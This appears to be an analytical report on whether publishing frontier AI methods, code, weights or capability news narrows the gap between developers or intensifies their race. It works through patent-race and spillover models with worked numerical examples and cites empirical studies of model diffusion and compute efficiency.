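# Does Publishing Frontier AI Research Narrow or Intensify the Race Between Developers?

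## What is published, and what it means for a race to narrow or intensify

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba in China. These companies compete for customers, staff and investment, and they differ widely in how much of their work they make public. Some post trained models online for anyone to download. Others sell access to their models and keep most of what went into them private. Publication means making research results available to everyone, whether as papers, code or trained models.

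The developer with the most capable technology at a given time is the leader, and any developer behind it is a follower. When a leader publishes, a follower can catch up sooner. Publishing also reduces the reward for getting ahead, because the next advance may stay exclusive for only a few months. The leader could then ease off, or both could push harder because the follower is now close enough to overtake. Careful analyses differ even on whether openness speeds up or slows down the race. Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), expected openness about science and code to tighten the race, whereas in the model of *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), laboratories that immediately publish every capability finding slow down to the pace of a coordinated group.

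### Four things a developer can make public

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "open", which covers very different releases. The OECD's *Balancing innovation transparency and risk in open weight models* explains that an AI model has several layers, and a developer can release some and hold back others. For a rival, the useful distinction is between methods, code, weights and news of what a system can do.

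A method is a way of building or training a model, such as a new architecture or a rule for how large a model to train on a given budget. Finding one is expensive because researchers have to run experiments to develop and check new algorithms, and these use compute, the processing power of specialised chips (*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, 2025). A rival who reads the result skips the failed attempts, but the saving can be modest. Ben Cottier studied the spread of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and eight similar models for Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (2022). Cottier estimated that disclosing all of a model's hyperparameters, the settings developers fix before training, saves a rival about 8% of the compute needed to replicate it, with a plausible range of 1% to 20%. The main obstacle to building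 such a model was compute, followed by expertise, and a paper supplies neither. Much of the expertise is tacit, since engineers learn to rescue failing training runs through practice.

Published code saves rivals engineering time, and it saves weaker rivals more. Cottier guessed that the lack of public training code delayed a GPT-3 imitation by EleutherAI, an independent research collective, by about two months, and one by Meta, which had far more staff and experience, by two weeks. These are one researcher's judgements and very uncertain, but the ordering is plausible because a company that already has its own working code gains little from someone else's.

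Weights are the numerical parameters that a model acquires in training and uses to turn a request into an answer. A model is open-weight if anyone can download them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 as examples, and stresses that a developer cannot recall weights after release. Open weights give a rival a working system without the cost of training it, and the rival can study it or fine-tune it (train it further for its own purpose). But they usually come without the recipe for making them. According to *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025), open weights provide "only the finished artifact", while the training data and the decisions behind them stay private. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe that the standard definition of open-source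 AI requires. Some smaller projects release more. *Puro-2B* (2026) uses the term "open-recipe" for releases that add the data, or enough detail to reconstruct it, along with training code and configurations. This matters for a race because a rival with only the weights has today's model but may not know how to build the next one.

News that something is possible, without an account of how to do it, is the easiest thing to publish and sometimes the most useful to a strong rival. Before GPT-3, Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and computing power to build something like it, but in Cottier's judgement they didn't know how useful such a model would be or how predictably language models improve with size. News can also be about cost. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, investors took its low price as information about how much compute AI would need and repriced chipmakers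 and data-centre companies, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026).

Knowledge can also pass from a developer to its competitors without publication. One way is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but a competitor can also do it by asking the stronger model many questions. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic is an interested party, and its account does not measure how much the three companies gained. Still, any comparison between publishing and secrecy has to account for what a company already reveals by selling access to its model.

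Bostrom reasoned that if every developer had the same methods, computing power and data would become the main differences between them. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) examines a related question, using 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 to estimate how far training compute, release date and developer each accounted for scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. For the top models, compute explained 80% to 90% of performance. Below the top, proprietary technique mattered much more, and some developers used compute up to 61 times as efficiently as small ones did.

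Based on those figures, a published method would help a follower more in building a cheap, decent model than in taking the lead. But the data end in early 2025, and this kind of statistical split cannot show what a company with plenty of chips would have achieved without good methods.

### Gap, race intensity and frontier speed

Three outcomes are easy to confuse. The gap is the distance between leader and follower. Race intensity is how much effort competitors put into getting ahead, and how much caution they give up for speed. Frontier speed is how fast the best available technology improves, whoever holds it.

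The gap can be measured in capability or in time. Mozilla, which advocates open models, reports both for the gap between the best open-weight model and the best closed one. On an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, the difference was five points on 1 September 2026, against an average of eight points, or about four months. The two measures can diverge, because a follower that stays four months behind falls further behind in capability if progress at the frontier speeds up.

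Race intensity is harder to observe. Its signs include spending, the time developers allow for safety testing, and the timing of releases. In the data from *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026), the leading developer's typical frontier release came one week after a rival's. That looks like companies timing releases in response to each other, although some releases will fall close together by chance when several companies release models every couple of months.

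An example with two invented developers, A and B, shows that narrowing and intensifying are separate outcomes. A leads, and B needs twelve months to reach A's current level. Each spends $10 billion a year on research, A on new problems and B on working out what A already knows. Then A publishes its training method, and B's lag falls to four months. How the two respond depends on what they are competing for.

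Suppose a government will award one large contract, a year from now, to whoever has the best model. Before the publication, B had little chance of winning. Now either could win, so both spend more, and A cuts its safety testing short. Suppose instead that there is no contract, and that an advance earns A $2 billion for every month in which B cannot match it. The publication shortens A's lead from twelve months to four, so an advance earns $8 billion instead of $24 billion. A drops the projects that would cost more than that, and B also cuts back because it can now read what it used to have to rediscover.

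| | Before publication | After, competing for one contract | After, competing for months of exclusive sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's lag behind A | 12 months | 4 months | 4 months |
| A's yearly research spending | $10 billion | $15 billion | $7 billion |
| B's yearly research spending | $10 billion | $14 billion | $4 billion |
| A's safety testing before a release | 8 weeks | 2 weeks | 8 weeks |

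The gap narrows by eight months whether or not a contract is at stake, but total spending rises to $29 billion with one and falls to $11 billion without one. The frontier's speed need not follow spending. If both developers cut back and B puts its $4 billion into problems that A has not touched, they spend $11 billion together on new work, a little more than the $10 billion that A used to spend alone. The frontier may then move faster even though the race is less intense. If B only copies, new work falls to $7 billion and the frontier probably slows.

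### How publication changes a race

Knowledge is unusual among the things a firm owns, because a rival can use it without using it up. When a firm benefits from another firm's knowledge without paying for it, economists call this a spillover. Publication enlarges the spillover, and its most direct effect is to make it cheaper for rivals to catch up.

How much publication lowers costs depends on who is reading. Cohen and Levinthal (1989) argued in *Innovation and Learning* that firms do research partly to learn from competitors, universities and government laboratories. A firm's absorptive capacity is its ability to use outside knowledge, which it builds by doing its own research. A company that has never trained a large model will get little from a paper about training one. If a firm must do research to benefit from what others publish, more publication can lead it to spend more on research,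 contrary to the usual worry about free-riding.

The same spillover reduces the leader's reward. Some of an innovator's profit reflects new value for customers, and some is revenue taken from rivals, which economists call business stealing. Bloom, Schankerman and van Reenen, in *Identifying technology spillovers and product market rivalry*, treat spillovers and business stealing as opposing forces. A firm gains when others' research adds to what it knows, and loses when rivals' research takes its customers. Business stealing gives companies a reason to spend more on research than the research is worth to society. So if publication reduces the reward for leading, it may prevent some wasteful effort, but it may also prevent worthwhile research.

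Distillation can make catching up cheaper and also reduce the reward for being ahead. *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (Sen, Wu and Ziani, 2026) considers a newcomer that buys outputs from an established company's model and trains a cheaper rival on them. Each extra batch of outputs improves the copy by less than the last, and the copy never becomes as good as the original, but it can still take customers who care more about price than quality. Users gain from the better alternative, and the established company can lose profit. The analysis holds the established company's product fixed, so it doesn't cover whether that company would respond by doing less research or by hurrying to the next model.

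That response depends partly on how close the competition has become. Economists have often studied this question using patent races, in which several firms spend money on the same research problem. The first to solve it wins the exclusive right to sell the invention for some years, and the others get little or nothing. AI developers seldom compete for a patent, but a large contract or an early hold on customers can be a similar prize. Extra spending is worth most when it might change who wins, which is more likely when the competitors are nearly equal. Publishing research that lets a follower catch up with the leader can therefore lead both to increase their efforts.

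Publication also adds to shared knowledge. Developers duplicate less work, and the leader can use followers' discoveries just as they use the leader's. This is the main way publication could speed up progress at the frontier without changing the gap between leader and followers. Mertens and colleagues estimated that shared technical progress let developers in late 2024 and early 2025 match a given score with 7.5 times less compute than in the first year of their data. Not all of that gain can be credited to publication, because their method counts as "shared" any improvement that developers made at about the same time, including ones that several of them found independently or learned by hiring each other's staff.

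Open weights also let companies that could never afford to train a frontier model enter the market by building products on one, and some may go on to do their own research. These entrants add to the total effort and divide the reward into smaller shares. But most people who download a model do not become contenders for the lead. Cottier estimated in 2022 that hundreds to thousands of people had the resources and skill to run a GPT-3-like model independently. The developers that built one in the two years after GPT-3 were almost certainly all well-funded technology companies or their partners.

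Finally, competitors learn from publications where they stand. A company may speed up if it learns that a rival is just behind, take more time over safety if it has a comfortable lead, and give up or copy if it is hopelessly behind. When research is kept secret, companies still react in these ways, but they act on guesses and can overestimate a rival's progress as easily as underestimate it.

### Why the question needs several kinds of evidence

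The effects work in opposite directions, so their net effect is an empirical question, and no single method can measure it. Theory can show what follows from stated assumptions. The example of A and B, for instance, shows on a small scale that the answer depends on what the competitors stand to win. But theory cannot show what real developers stand to win or how they see it.

In an experiment, a researcher decides at random which participants see their rivals' progress. If those participants then try harder than the others, the researcher can attribute the difference to that information. But the competition is less realistic than a race between AI developers, because people in a laboratory usually compete for small sums over an hour or so, and they don't buy chips or rely on skills that took years to build.

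A natural experiment comes closer to real firms. It compares firms affected by a change in law or circumstance with firms that were not. Bloom and colleagues used changes in federal and state tax incentives, which made research cheaper for some American firms than for others, for reasons largely unrelated to what their rivals were doing. They traced how the extra research affected other firms and found that knowledge spillovers outweighed business stealing by a wide margin. This result may not carry over to frontier AI, because the firms they studied were not training frontier models, and a tax incentive changes how much research a firm does, which is different from changing how much of it the firm publishes.

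Observational studies of AI itself cover the relevant companies and technology, but they provide the weakest evidence about causes. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) shows that the models of 2026 lie closer to the performance frontier than those of 2025 did. Published methods could have produced that pattern, but so could distillation or followers buying more chips, and leaderboard scores alone don't show which did.

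## Patent-race models: how hard firms compete when rivals are close

In the simplest models of a patent race, a firm that has worked for three years without making the discovery is no closer to it than one that started yesterday. Because no firm is ever ahead, these models can't be used to study what happens when a leader publishes. They do show how firms respond to more rivals, which matters here because published code and open weights can bring more companies into a race.

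### More rivals, with nobody in front

*Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979) models a race in which each firm invests once, at the start, and a larger investment gives it a better chance of finishing in any given month. When another rival joins, every firm becomes less likely to win, but the cost of taking part stays the same, so each firm invests less. The discovery still comes sooner on average, because the extra firm adds more than the others cut.

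A year later, *Market Structure and Innovation* (Lee and Wilde, 1980) changed one assumption and reversed the result for effort. Its firms pay a fixed entry cost, then pay for research as they go until one of them wins. An extra rival still reduces each firm's chance of winning, but it also shortens how long every firm has to pay. And it lowers the value of staying in the race, which increases the gain from winning now. Each firm therefore works harder.

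An invented example shows how far apart the two results are. The prize is $16 billion, there is no interest or entry cost, and research costs rise with the square of a firm's speed. A firm whose speed would bring success in one year on average pays $8 billion once in Loury's version and $8 billion every year in Lee and Wilde's.

| | Two firms | Four firms |
|---|---|---|
| **Paying once, at the start** | | |
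| Each firm's payment | $2.0 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Average time to the discovery | 12 months | 7 months |
| **Paying until somebody wins** | | |
| Each firm's spending per year | $3.6 billion | $5.9 billion |
| Average time to the discovery | 9 months | 3.5 months |
| Each firm's average total spending | $2.7 billion | $1.7 billion |

In this example, the two models give different results for how hard each firm works during the race, but in both, when there are more rivals, each firm spends less in total and the discovery comes sooner.

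AI developers have both kinds of cost. A company committed to years of payments for a data centre fits Loury's model, since it owes the money even if a rival wins. Researchers' time and rented computing power are closer to Lee and Wilde's model, because a company that loses can move them to another project. So even if publication brings in more competitors, we cannot tell from these models whether each competitor will try harder.

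### When a small lead ends the race

In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues showed that an arbitrarily small lead can make the other firm give up. In their first example, two firms get better at research with experience, and one starts slightly earlier. The prize would cover the costs of one firm, but not of both if they kept going until the discovery.

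The argument works backwards from a later point in the race. Both firms gain experience at the same rate, so the early starter will be the first to reach the point where continuing is profitable even against a rival that never quits. The later starter would still expect a loss at that moment, so it would have to leave. Because it can foresee this, it has no reason to keep spending and quits at once, even though research is partly luck and its chance of winning may have been almost as good as the leader's. A follower will stay in only if it has some prospect of becoming the more likely winner.

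Fudenberg and colleagues then gave the follower two ways to get in front. One is a project with two stages, in which a lucky breakthrough in the first stage can carry the follower past a more experienced rival. The other is secrecy. In this version each firm chooses in every period whether to stop, advance one step, or advance two steps at more than double the cost, and sees what its rival did only when the period is over. A firm that trails by one step might catch up before the leader notices. The outcomes depend sharply on the gap:

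- If the firms are level and not too far from the finish, both take the expensive double steps.
- If one firm trails by a single step, it sometimes quits and sometimes sprints. The leader varies its pace too, because it would lose its advantage if it always took the cheap option.
- If the gap is two steps or more, the follower quits and the leader slows to the cheapest pace.

As the delay in seeing a rival's progress shrinks towards zero, even a one-step lead makes the follower quit.

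So the effect of publication depends heavily on what the leader makes public. If the leader announces its progress, rivals learn of it sooner. In this model that helps secure the lead, because firms that can see each other's progress cannot surprise each other. Publishing the knowledge itself moves the follower forward, and a follower that quit when it was two steps behind has reason to return if this draws it level. Publishing a benchmark score could therefore have the opposite effect on the race from publishing a training recipe. The model assumes that all firms know from the start that the invention is possible and what it is worth, so it leaves out the kind of news that GPT-3 gave OpenAI's rivals.

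Fudenberg and colleagues found that raising the value of the patent has no effect when the gap between firms is two steps or more, so in their model a bigger prize is no substitute for shared knowledge. When firms are level or nearly level, a more valuable patent makes them race hard over a longer stretch.

Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, reached a similar conclusion about races without chance. The eventual winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival, and when competition does affect its behaviour, it does so only in the first stage. These extreme results depend on how certain the follower can be that it will stay behind. Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, added technological uncertainty and found that rivalry had a more gradual effect. In their main model, the leader works harder than the follower, and effort increases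 as the gap narrows.

### Sharing a result with a follower that has quit

Grossman and Shapiro's *Dynamic R&D Competition* (1985 working paper; article version 1987) comes closest to modelling publication directly. Two firms must each complete two equally difficult stages, which the paper describes as research and development. Each firm sees when the other finishes the first stage and can change its own spending at any time.

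The leader in this race always works harder than the follower. If the follower also completes the first stage, both firms speed up. The follower works harder because its next success would win the prize, whereas before it would only have drawn level. The leader works harder because it has lost its one-stage lead and would now lose the race if its rival succeeded next. Each firm also increases its effort in response to the other's increase.

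The effect on competition is less clear earlier, when one firm first pulls ahead. Being nearer the prize encourages the leader to push harder, but it may also relax if its rival is now less of a threat. In Grossman and Shapiro's simulations, the leader usually sped up and the follower slowed down or dropped out. The follower was most likely to drop out when the fixed cost of staying in was high or the prize was small.

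In the same model, the leader can license its first-stage result to the follower. The follower then moves straight to the second stage, even if it would otherwise have quit. The firms no longer duplicate work, but they enter the most competitive part of the race, which they might otherwise have avoided. Licensing raises their joint profits only if they save more than they lose to the extra rivalry.

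For example, suppose two firms are competing for a $45 billion prize in a two-stage race, and interest is negligible. Each firm pays $10 billion a year to stay in the race, plus a research cost that rises with the square of its speed. That research cost is $10 billion a year at a speed that would finish a stage in one year on average. When one firm completes the first stage, the other quits because catching up would cost more than it would be worth. The leader then spends $20 billion a year and expects to finish in a year. If the leader's first-stage result becomes public, both firms enter the second stage and each spends about $39 billion a year. Total spending per year nearly quadruples, and the expected time to finish falls to three and a half months.

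In this way publication can restart a race that was over. In the example, it also reduces the leader's expected profit from $25 billion to $11 billion. A licence fee could make up some of that loss, but a developer that posts its method online gets no fee. A leader would therefore need a reason from outside this model to publish for free.

Publication can only revive a company's efforts if that company has given up or slowed down. The followers at the AI frontier have not quit, and the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only a few months. The restart effect is therefore more likely to apply to firms that have settled for building products on other companies' models. In patent-race models, publication has less effect on rivals that are already close.

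### A race that never finishes

A patent race ends when one firm wins, but AI developers go on to the next model. *Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation* (Aghion, Harris and colleagues, 2000) models competition that continues indefinitely, in which a follower must catch up before it can take the lead. *Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) derives exact formulas for a simple version and compares that version with British patent data.

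Two firms sell competing products and are either level or one step apart. A leader earns profit p, a follower earns nothing, and level firms earn (1 − D)p each, where D is the share of its profit that a leader loses when its rival draws level. D is 0.5 if level firms avoid a price war and split the profit, and 1 if they compete all of it away.

A firm that makes an effort n has a chance n per unit of time of moving up one step. This costs it n²/2, so doubling its effort quadruples the cost. A follower also has a chance h of catching up by copying, even if it does no research. In the 2000 paper, h is higher when patent law and other rules do less to restrict the use of a rival's discoveries. Publishing methods, code or weights would also raise h.

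Let V₁, V₀ and V₋₁ be the value of being ahead, level and behind, n₀ the effort of each firm when they are level, f the follower's effort, and r the rate at which firms discount future profits. Then:

rV₁ = p − (f + h)(V₁ − V₀)

rV₀ = (1 − D)p + n₀(V₁ − V₀) − n₀(V₀ − V₋₁) − n₀²/2

rV₋₁ = (f + h)(V₀ − V₋₁) − f²/2

The leader collects its profit and risks losing its lead, either to the follower's research or to copying. A level firm may move ahead or fall behind, and pays for its research. The follower earns nothing for now and pays for a chance to draw level. Each firm adds effort until the cost of a little more equals what it gains from a step, so n₀ = V₁ − V₀ and f = V₀ − V₋₁. Subtracting each line from the one above it, with r close to zero, gives:

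n₀²/2 + hn₀ = Dp

f²/2 + (h + n₀)f = (1 − D)p + n₀²/2

The solutions are:

n₀ = −h + √(h² + 2Dp)

f = −(h + n₀) + √(h² + n₀² + 2p)

Easier copying (a higher h) lowers n₀, the research effort of each firm when the two are level, because a lead that rivals can soon copy is worth less. But it also makes followers catch up more often. Over a long period the firms become level as often as they stop being level, so the share of time they spend level is (f + h)/(2n₀ + f + h). Frontier speed is that share multiplied by 2n₀, since only level firms push the frontier forward in this version of the model. Total effort also includes the follower's effort, f, during the rest of the time.

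The figures below are this report's own calculation from these formulas, with p = 1, which only fixes the units, and D = 0.5.

| Ease of catching up (h) | Effort of each firm when level | Follower's effort | Share of time level | Average total effort | Frontier speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 1.07 | 0.54 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
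| 2 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.82 | 0.43 | 0.39 |

As copying gets easier (higher h), the firms are level more often but compete less hard. Their total effort falls by more than half between h = 0 and h = 2. The frontier's speed hardly changes at first, because the firms spend more time level, when both push the frontier forward, and this offsets each firm's weaker effort. Beyond about h = 0.5, the loss of effort outweighs this effect and the frontier advances more slowly.

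This looks like the opposite of Grossman and Shapiro's race, where sharing a result made both firms work harder. The results differ largely because sharing in their race is a single surprise, while here it is a lasting policy. Suppose h is 0, one firm is ahead, and it unexpectedly publishes everything it knows. Total effort jumps from 0.73, all of it the follower's, to 2.00, because both firms are now competing for the next lead and expect to keep their discoveries to themselves. If they expect every later advance to leak as well, the next lead is worth less, and they work less to win it. An open release should therefore intensify a race more if the company then returns to secrecy than if it always publishes.

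The size of the effect on the frontier depends on D. At D = 0.5, level firms earn comfortable profits and have only a moderate incentive to pull ahead. If they compete all their profit away, so that D = 1, frontier speed rises from 0.49 at h = 0 to 0.64 at h = 1, and is still 0.62 at h = 2. Total effort also falls in this case, from 0.97 to 0.64, but much less steeply than at D = 0.5. So if AI developers with equally good models undercut each other on price, publication could speed up the frontier more than the table suggests.

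### What changes when the assumptions do

The least realistic feature of the simple version is that the leader does no research. It would gain nothing from another step, because the follower would automatically learn its previous technology and stay one step behind. In the 2000 paper, Aghion and colleagues dropped this limit and let a lead grow to any length, so leaders keep doing research. When each step is small and products are not perfect substitutes, a leader does about as much research as either firm does when they are level. The frontier still moves about twice as fast when the firms are level, but only because two firms are advancing it.

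When leads can grow beyond one step, frontier speed still rises and then falls as copying gets easier, so the one-step limit does not produce that pattern. A little copying almost always raised growth, with exceptions only where competition between products was close to its maximum. Because of these exceptions, the D = 1 figures above may not hold once leads can grow. Growth always fell towards zero as copying became very easy.

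The longer version also assumes, generously, that a follower can close a gap of any length with one success. When steps are small, a follower therefore tries harder the further behind it is, whereas followers in the patent races try less hard. *Two Ways to the Top* allows for both reactions. Ordinary research costs a follower more the further behind it is, but the follower can switch to a "crazy" method that seldom works and costs the same at any distance. Once the gap is large enough, it switches, and it overtakes the leader if the method works. By this logic, publication that keeps followers close would also make them less likely to try methods different from the leader's.

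The models have only two firms and allow no entry. Aghion and colleagues called this a strong assumption in the 2000 paper. They expected entry to reinforce their results on product competition, but made no such prediction about copying. In Cavenaile, Celik and Tian (2026), firms' decisions about entry and innovation determine the number of competitors. This is more realistic for AI, because a leader that publishes helps every company behind it, including some that are not yet in the market. Several followers may catch up with the leader at once, and the firms may then compete away more of the profit than two would, which would bring D closer to 1. But a developer that expects many rivals to follow every advance may decide that the next one is not worth the cost.

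In these models, effort means research, and more of it brings the next step sooner at a known cost. Firms cannot save time by skipping safety tests, and their discoveries cannot harm anyone. The fall in total effort in the table is therefore evidence about only half of what this report means by race intensity. Firms could spend less on research and still release AI models too early, particularly if they are level 82% of the time and expect any lead to be short.

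Finally, the model gives the follower h without any work on its part, which conflicts with Cohen and Levinthal's argument that firms need to do their own research to use other people's. Suppose instead that copying gives an idle follower nothing, but publication doubles what a follower achieves with each unit of effort. Starting from h = 0 and D = 0.5, the follower's effort then rises from 0.73 to 0.90, whereas it fell in the table. Level firms still reduce their effort, from 1.00 to 0.33 each, because any lead they gain is still short-lived. Total effort falls from 1.07 to 0.72 and frontier speed from 0.54 to 0.48, but a larger share of the remaining effort goes into catching up.

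Real developers also choose how much to reveal, and their interests depend on whether they are ahead or behind. A leader always loses when its rival catches up. Yet with D = 0.5, each firm's long-run average profit rises from 0.27 to 0.43 as h goes from 0 to 1, because both save on research and each is the follower half the time. Both would therefore gain from a binding agreement to publish, though the leader would be tempted to break it. With D = 1, average profit falls from 0.17 to 0.16, so they would not gain from such an agreement.

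## Spillover models: the incentive to invest and the choice to publish

Once a company has made a discovery, everyone else could use it at almost no extra cost, so society benefits most if it is free. But a company that has to give its discoveries away has little reason to pay for them. Arrow (1962) set out this conflict in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*. Patents and secrecy reward inventors, but only by keeping other people from using their discoveries. Even with that reward, Arrow expected a market economy to spend too little on research.

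Selling knowledge doesn't fully solve the problem. Arrow pointed out that buyers can't judge what information is worth without seeing it, and once they've seen it, they no longer need to pay. In Grossman and Shapiro's race, the leader could license its first-stage result for a fee, but an AI developer selling a training method would first have to reveal enough of it to convince rivals of its value.

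Spence (1984), in *Cost Reduction, Competition, and Industry Performance*, stressed that knowledge leaks partly offset the weaker incentive to do research, because more than one firm uses each result. An industry in which all knowledge leaks may therefore do less research and still advance as fast.

### A model with two firms

Both effects are present in a short model by d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*. Two firms sell the same product. Each decides how much research to do, sees what the other has done, and then decides how much to produce. Research lowers the cost of making a unit, and a share b of each firm's cost reduction leaks to the other. With b = 0 the firms keep everything secret, and with b = 1 each gets the full benefit of the other's work. Firm 1's cost per unit is

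A − x₁ − bx₂

where A is the cost before any research, and x₁ and x₂ are the amounts that each firm's research takes off its own cost. The price is a − Q, where Q is the two firms' total output. Research of x costs x², so doing twice as much costs four times as much. The size of the market is a − A, which is set to 1 here.

The solution starts with production. Each firm adds output until one more unit would no longer raise its profit. Solving for both firms together gives

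q₁ = [1 + 2(x₁ + bx₂) − (x₂ + bx₁)] / 3 = [1 + (2 − b)x₁ + (2b − 1)x₂] / 3

Firm 1 sells more when its own cost falls and less when its rival's does. Its profit before research costs is q₁², so it chooses x₁ to make q₁² − x₁² as large as possible. The result is x₁ = (2 − b)q₁/3. The 2 is the benefit of a lower cost, and the b is the harm from also lowering the rival's. Because the firms are identical, both do the same amount of research:

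x = (2 − b) / (9 − (2 − b)(1 + b))

Each firm's cost falls by (1 + b)x, which includes what it gets from the other.

| | b = 0 | b = 0.5 | b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm's own research (x) | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Each firm's cost reduction | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Each firm's spending on research (x²) | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Each firm's profit | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Own research if the firms plan it jointly | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.40 |

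Research falls by half as b, the share of each result that leaks, rises from 0 to 1. The technology improves most when b is one half, and it improves as much with no secrecy as with complete secrecy, for a quarter of the research spending. If we measure race intensity by research spending and frontier speed by cost reduction, publication makes this race less intense without necessarily slowing the technology. In the step-by-step model, frontier speed also rose and then fell as copying became easier.

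The last row is for firms that agree on how much research to do but still compete for customers. With b = 1, they do almost three times as much research as they would if each decided alone, because each now takes into account the benefit to the other. With b = 0, they do less than half as much, because a firm's research then only hurts its rival. The two effects balance at b = 0.5. Companies that publish everything may therefore need some joint planning or outside funding to keep research up.

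The model has no leader or follower, and each firm does research only once. It therefore cannot show whether publication closes a gap.

### When using published work takes effort

With b = 1, a firm with no researchers would get its rival's full cost reduction. Cohen and Levinthal proposed that a firm needs absorptive capacity, the ability to use others' findings, which it builds by doing its own research. If the model includes this, leaks can raise research instead of lowering it.

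Leahy and Neary (2007), in *Absorptive capacity, R&D spillovers, and public policy*, discuss several ways to write this as an equation. One, which they take from Kamien and Zang, fits easily into the two-firm model:

usable part of a rival's research = (1 − d) × (own research)^d × (rival's research)^(1 − d)

Here d is the difficulty of absorbing outside knowledge. At d = 0 a firm can, without effort, use everything its rival publishes, as d'Aspremont and Jacquemin assumed, and at d = 1 it can use none of it. At d = 0.5, two firms that do equal amounts of research can each use half of the other's, and a firm that does no research learns nothing from its rival.

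With this change, each firm's research becomes

x = m / (9 − m(1 + b(1 − d))), where m = 2 + 2bd(1 − d) − b(1 − d)²

The new term, 2bd(1 − d), is the extra return a firm gets on its own research because that research lets it use more of its rival's.

| | b = 0 | b = 0.5 | b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own research, no effort needed to absorb (d = 0) | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Own research, moderate effort needed (d = 0.5) | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
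| Cost reduction, d = 0 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Cost reduction, d = 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.60 |

At d = 0.5, publication increases research and roughly doubles the improvement in technology. Learning doesn't have to be very hard for publication to increase research. With b = 1, firms do more research than under secrecy once d exceeds about 0.2. Research eventually falls as d rises, and at d = 1 it is back at 0.29 because neither firm can use what the other publishes. Leahy and Neary criticised Cohen and Levinthal's own formula because in it harder learning always makes a firm's research more valuable, even when learning is close to impossible.

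Leahy and Neary also give a formula for how much a rival's research is worth to a firm compared with its own. With b = 1 and d = 0.5, the rival's research is worth one fifth as much. A company could therefore publish everything, and its competitors would benefit only as much as if it had leaked a small part.

For AI, the form of publication probably affects d as well as b. A paper takes the most effort to use, tested code takes less, and downloaded weights take hardly any. In the model, when results are fully published, each firm does 0.40 units of research if they are moderately hard to absorb and 0.14 if absorbing them takes no effort. So publishing a paper might encourage rivals to do more research, while releasing ready-to-use weights might discourage them. Weights would discourage research less at a company that wants to build the next AI model, because they usually come without the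 training recipe.

Openness can also affect which ideas researchers pursue. Aghion and Jaravel, in *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth*, describe a model by Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein in which researchers sometimes abandon a promising idea because they lack the skill or interest to continue. If they have published it, someone better suited can take it up, so more lines of research survive. The model is about academics who choose their own topics, so it applies less well to a company whose managers decide what its staff work on. But other laboratories can still use an idea that one laboratory has published and then dropped.

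### Why a firm might publish on purpose

So far b has been a fixed feature of the industry. Suppose instead that each firm decides, before starting research, whether to publish all of its results or none, and that reading them takes no effort. The two-firm model then gives these profits:

| | Rival publishes | Rival keeps its results secret |
|---|---|---|
| Firm publishes | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Firm keeps its results secret | 0.23 | 0.10 |

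The choice to publish is a prisoner's dilemma. Each firm earns more by keeping its research secret, whatever its rival does, but both would earn more if both published than if neither did.

If only one firm publishes, it cuts its own research to 0.07, while the other raises its research to 0.43 and pulls far ahead. The two firms' total spending rises from 0.16 to 0.19, whereas it falls to 0.04 if both publish. A developer that publishes while its rivals only read may therefore intensify the race and fall behind.

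A firm that publishes by choice must then have a reason that this model leaves out. De Fraja (1993), in *Strategic Spillovers in Patent Races*, considered races in which the loser also benefits from the discovery. In such a race, a firm that helps a rival is more likely to lose, but the discovery also comes sooner.

A firm gains by helping its rival when losing today would be worth more to it than continuing the race. Suppose two firms would each need two years on average to make a discovery alone. Each spends $3 billion a year and discounts future income at 10% a year. The winner gets $10 billion. If the loser gets $6 billion, the race is worth $4.5 billion to each firm at the start, and a firm that gives its rival enough help to double the rival's speed raises its own expected return to $5 billion. If the loser gets only $2 billion, the same help reduces the firm's expected return from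 $2.7 billion to $2.5 billion. This result doesn't depend on patents. It could apply to an AI developer that expects to earn nearly as much from a breakthrough whoever makes it, but such a developer has little reason to race.

Baker and Mezzetti (2005), in *Disclosure as a Strategy in the Patent Race*, offered an explanation that does depend on patents. A patent office grants a patent only if an invention is sufficiently new compared with what is already public. When a firm publishes, it adds to what is public, so a rival close to a patentable invention has to go further. This prolongs the race and gives the firm that published more time to win.

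This explanation carries over poorly to AI. Nobody has to prove that a model is novel before selling it, and a rival that reads about a method can use it to improve its own product. The closest equivalent is to release a free model just before a competitor starts charging for a similar one. But that works by reducing what customers will pay for the competitor's model, and the competitor still benefits from the release.

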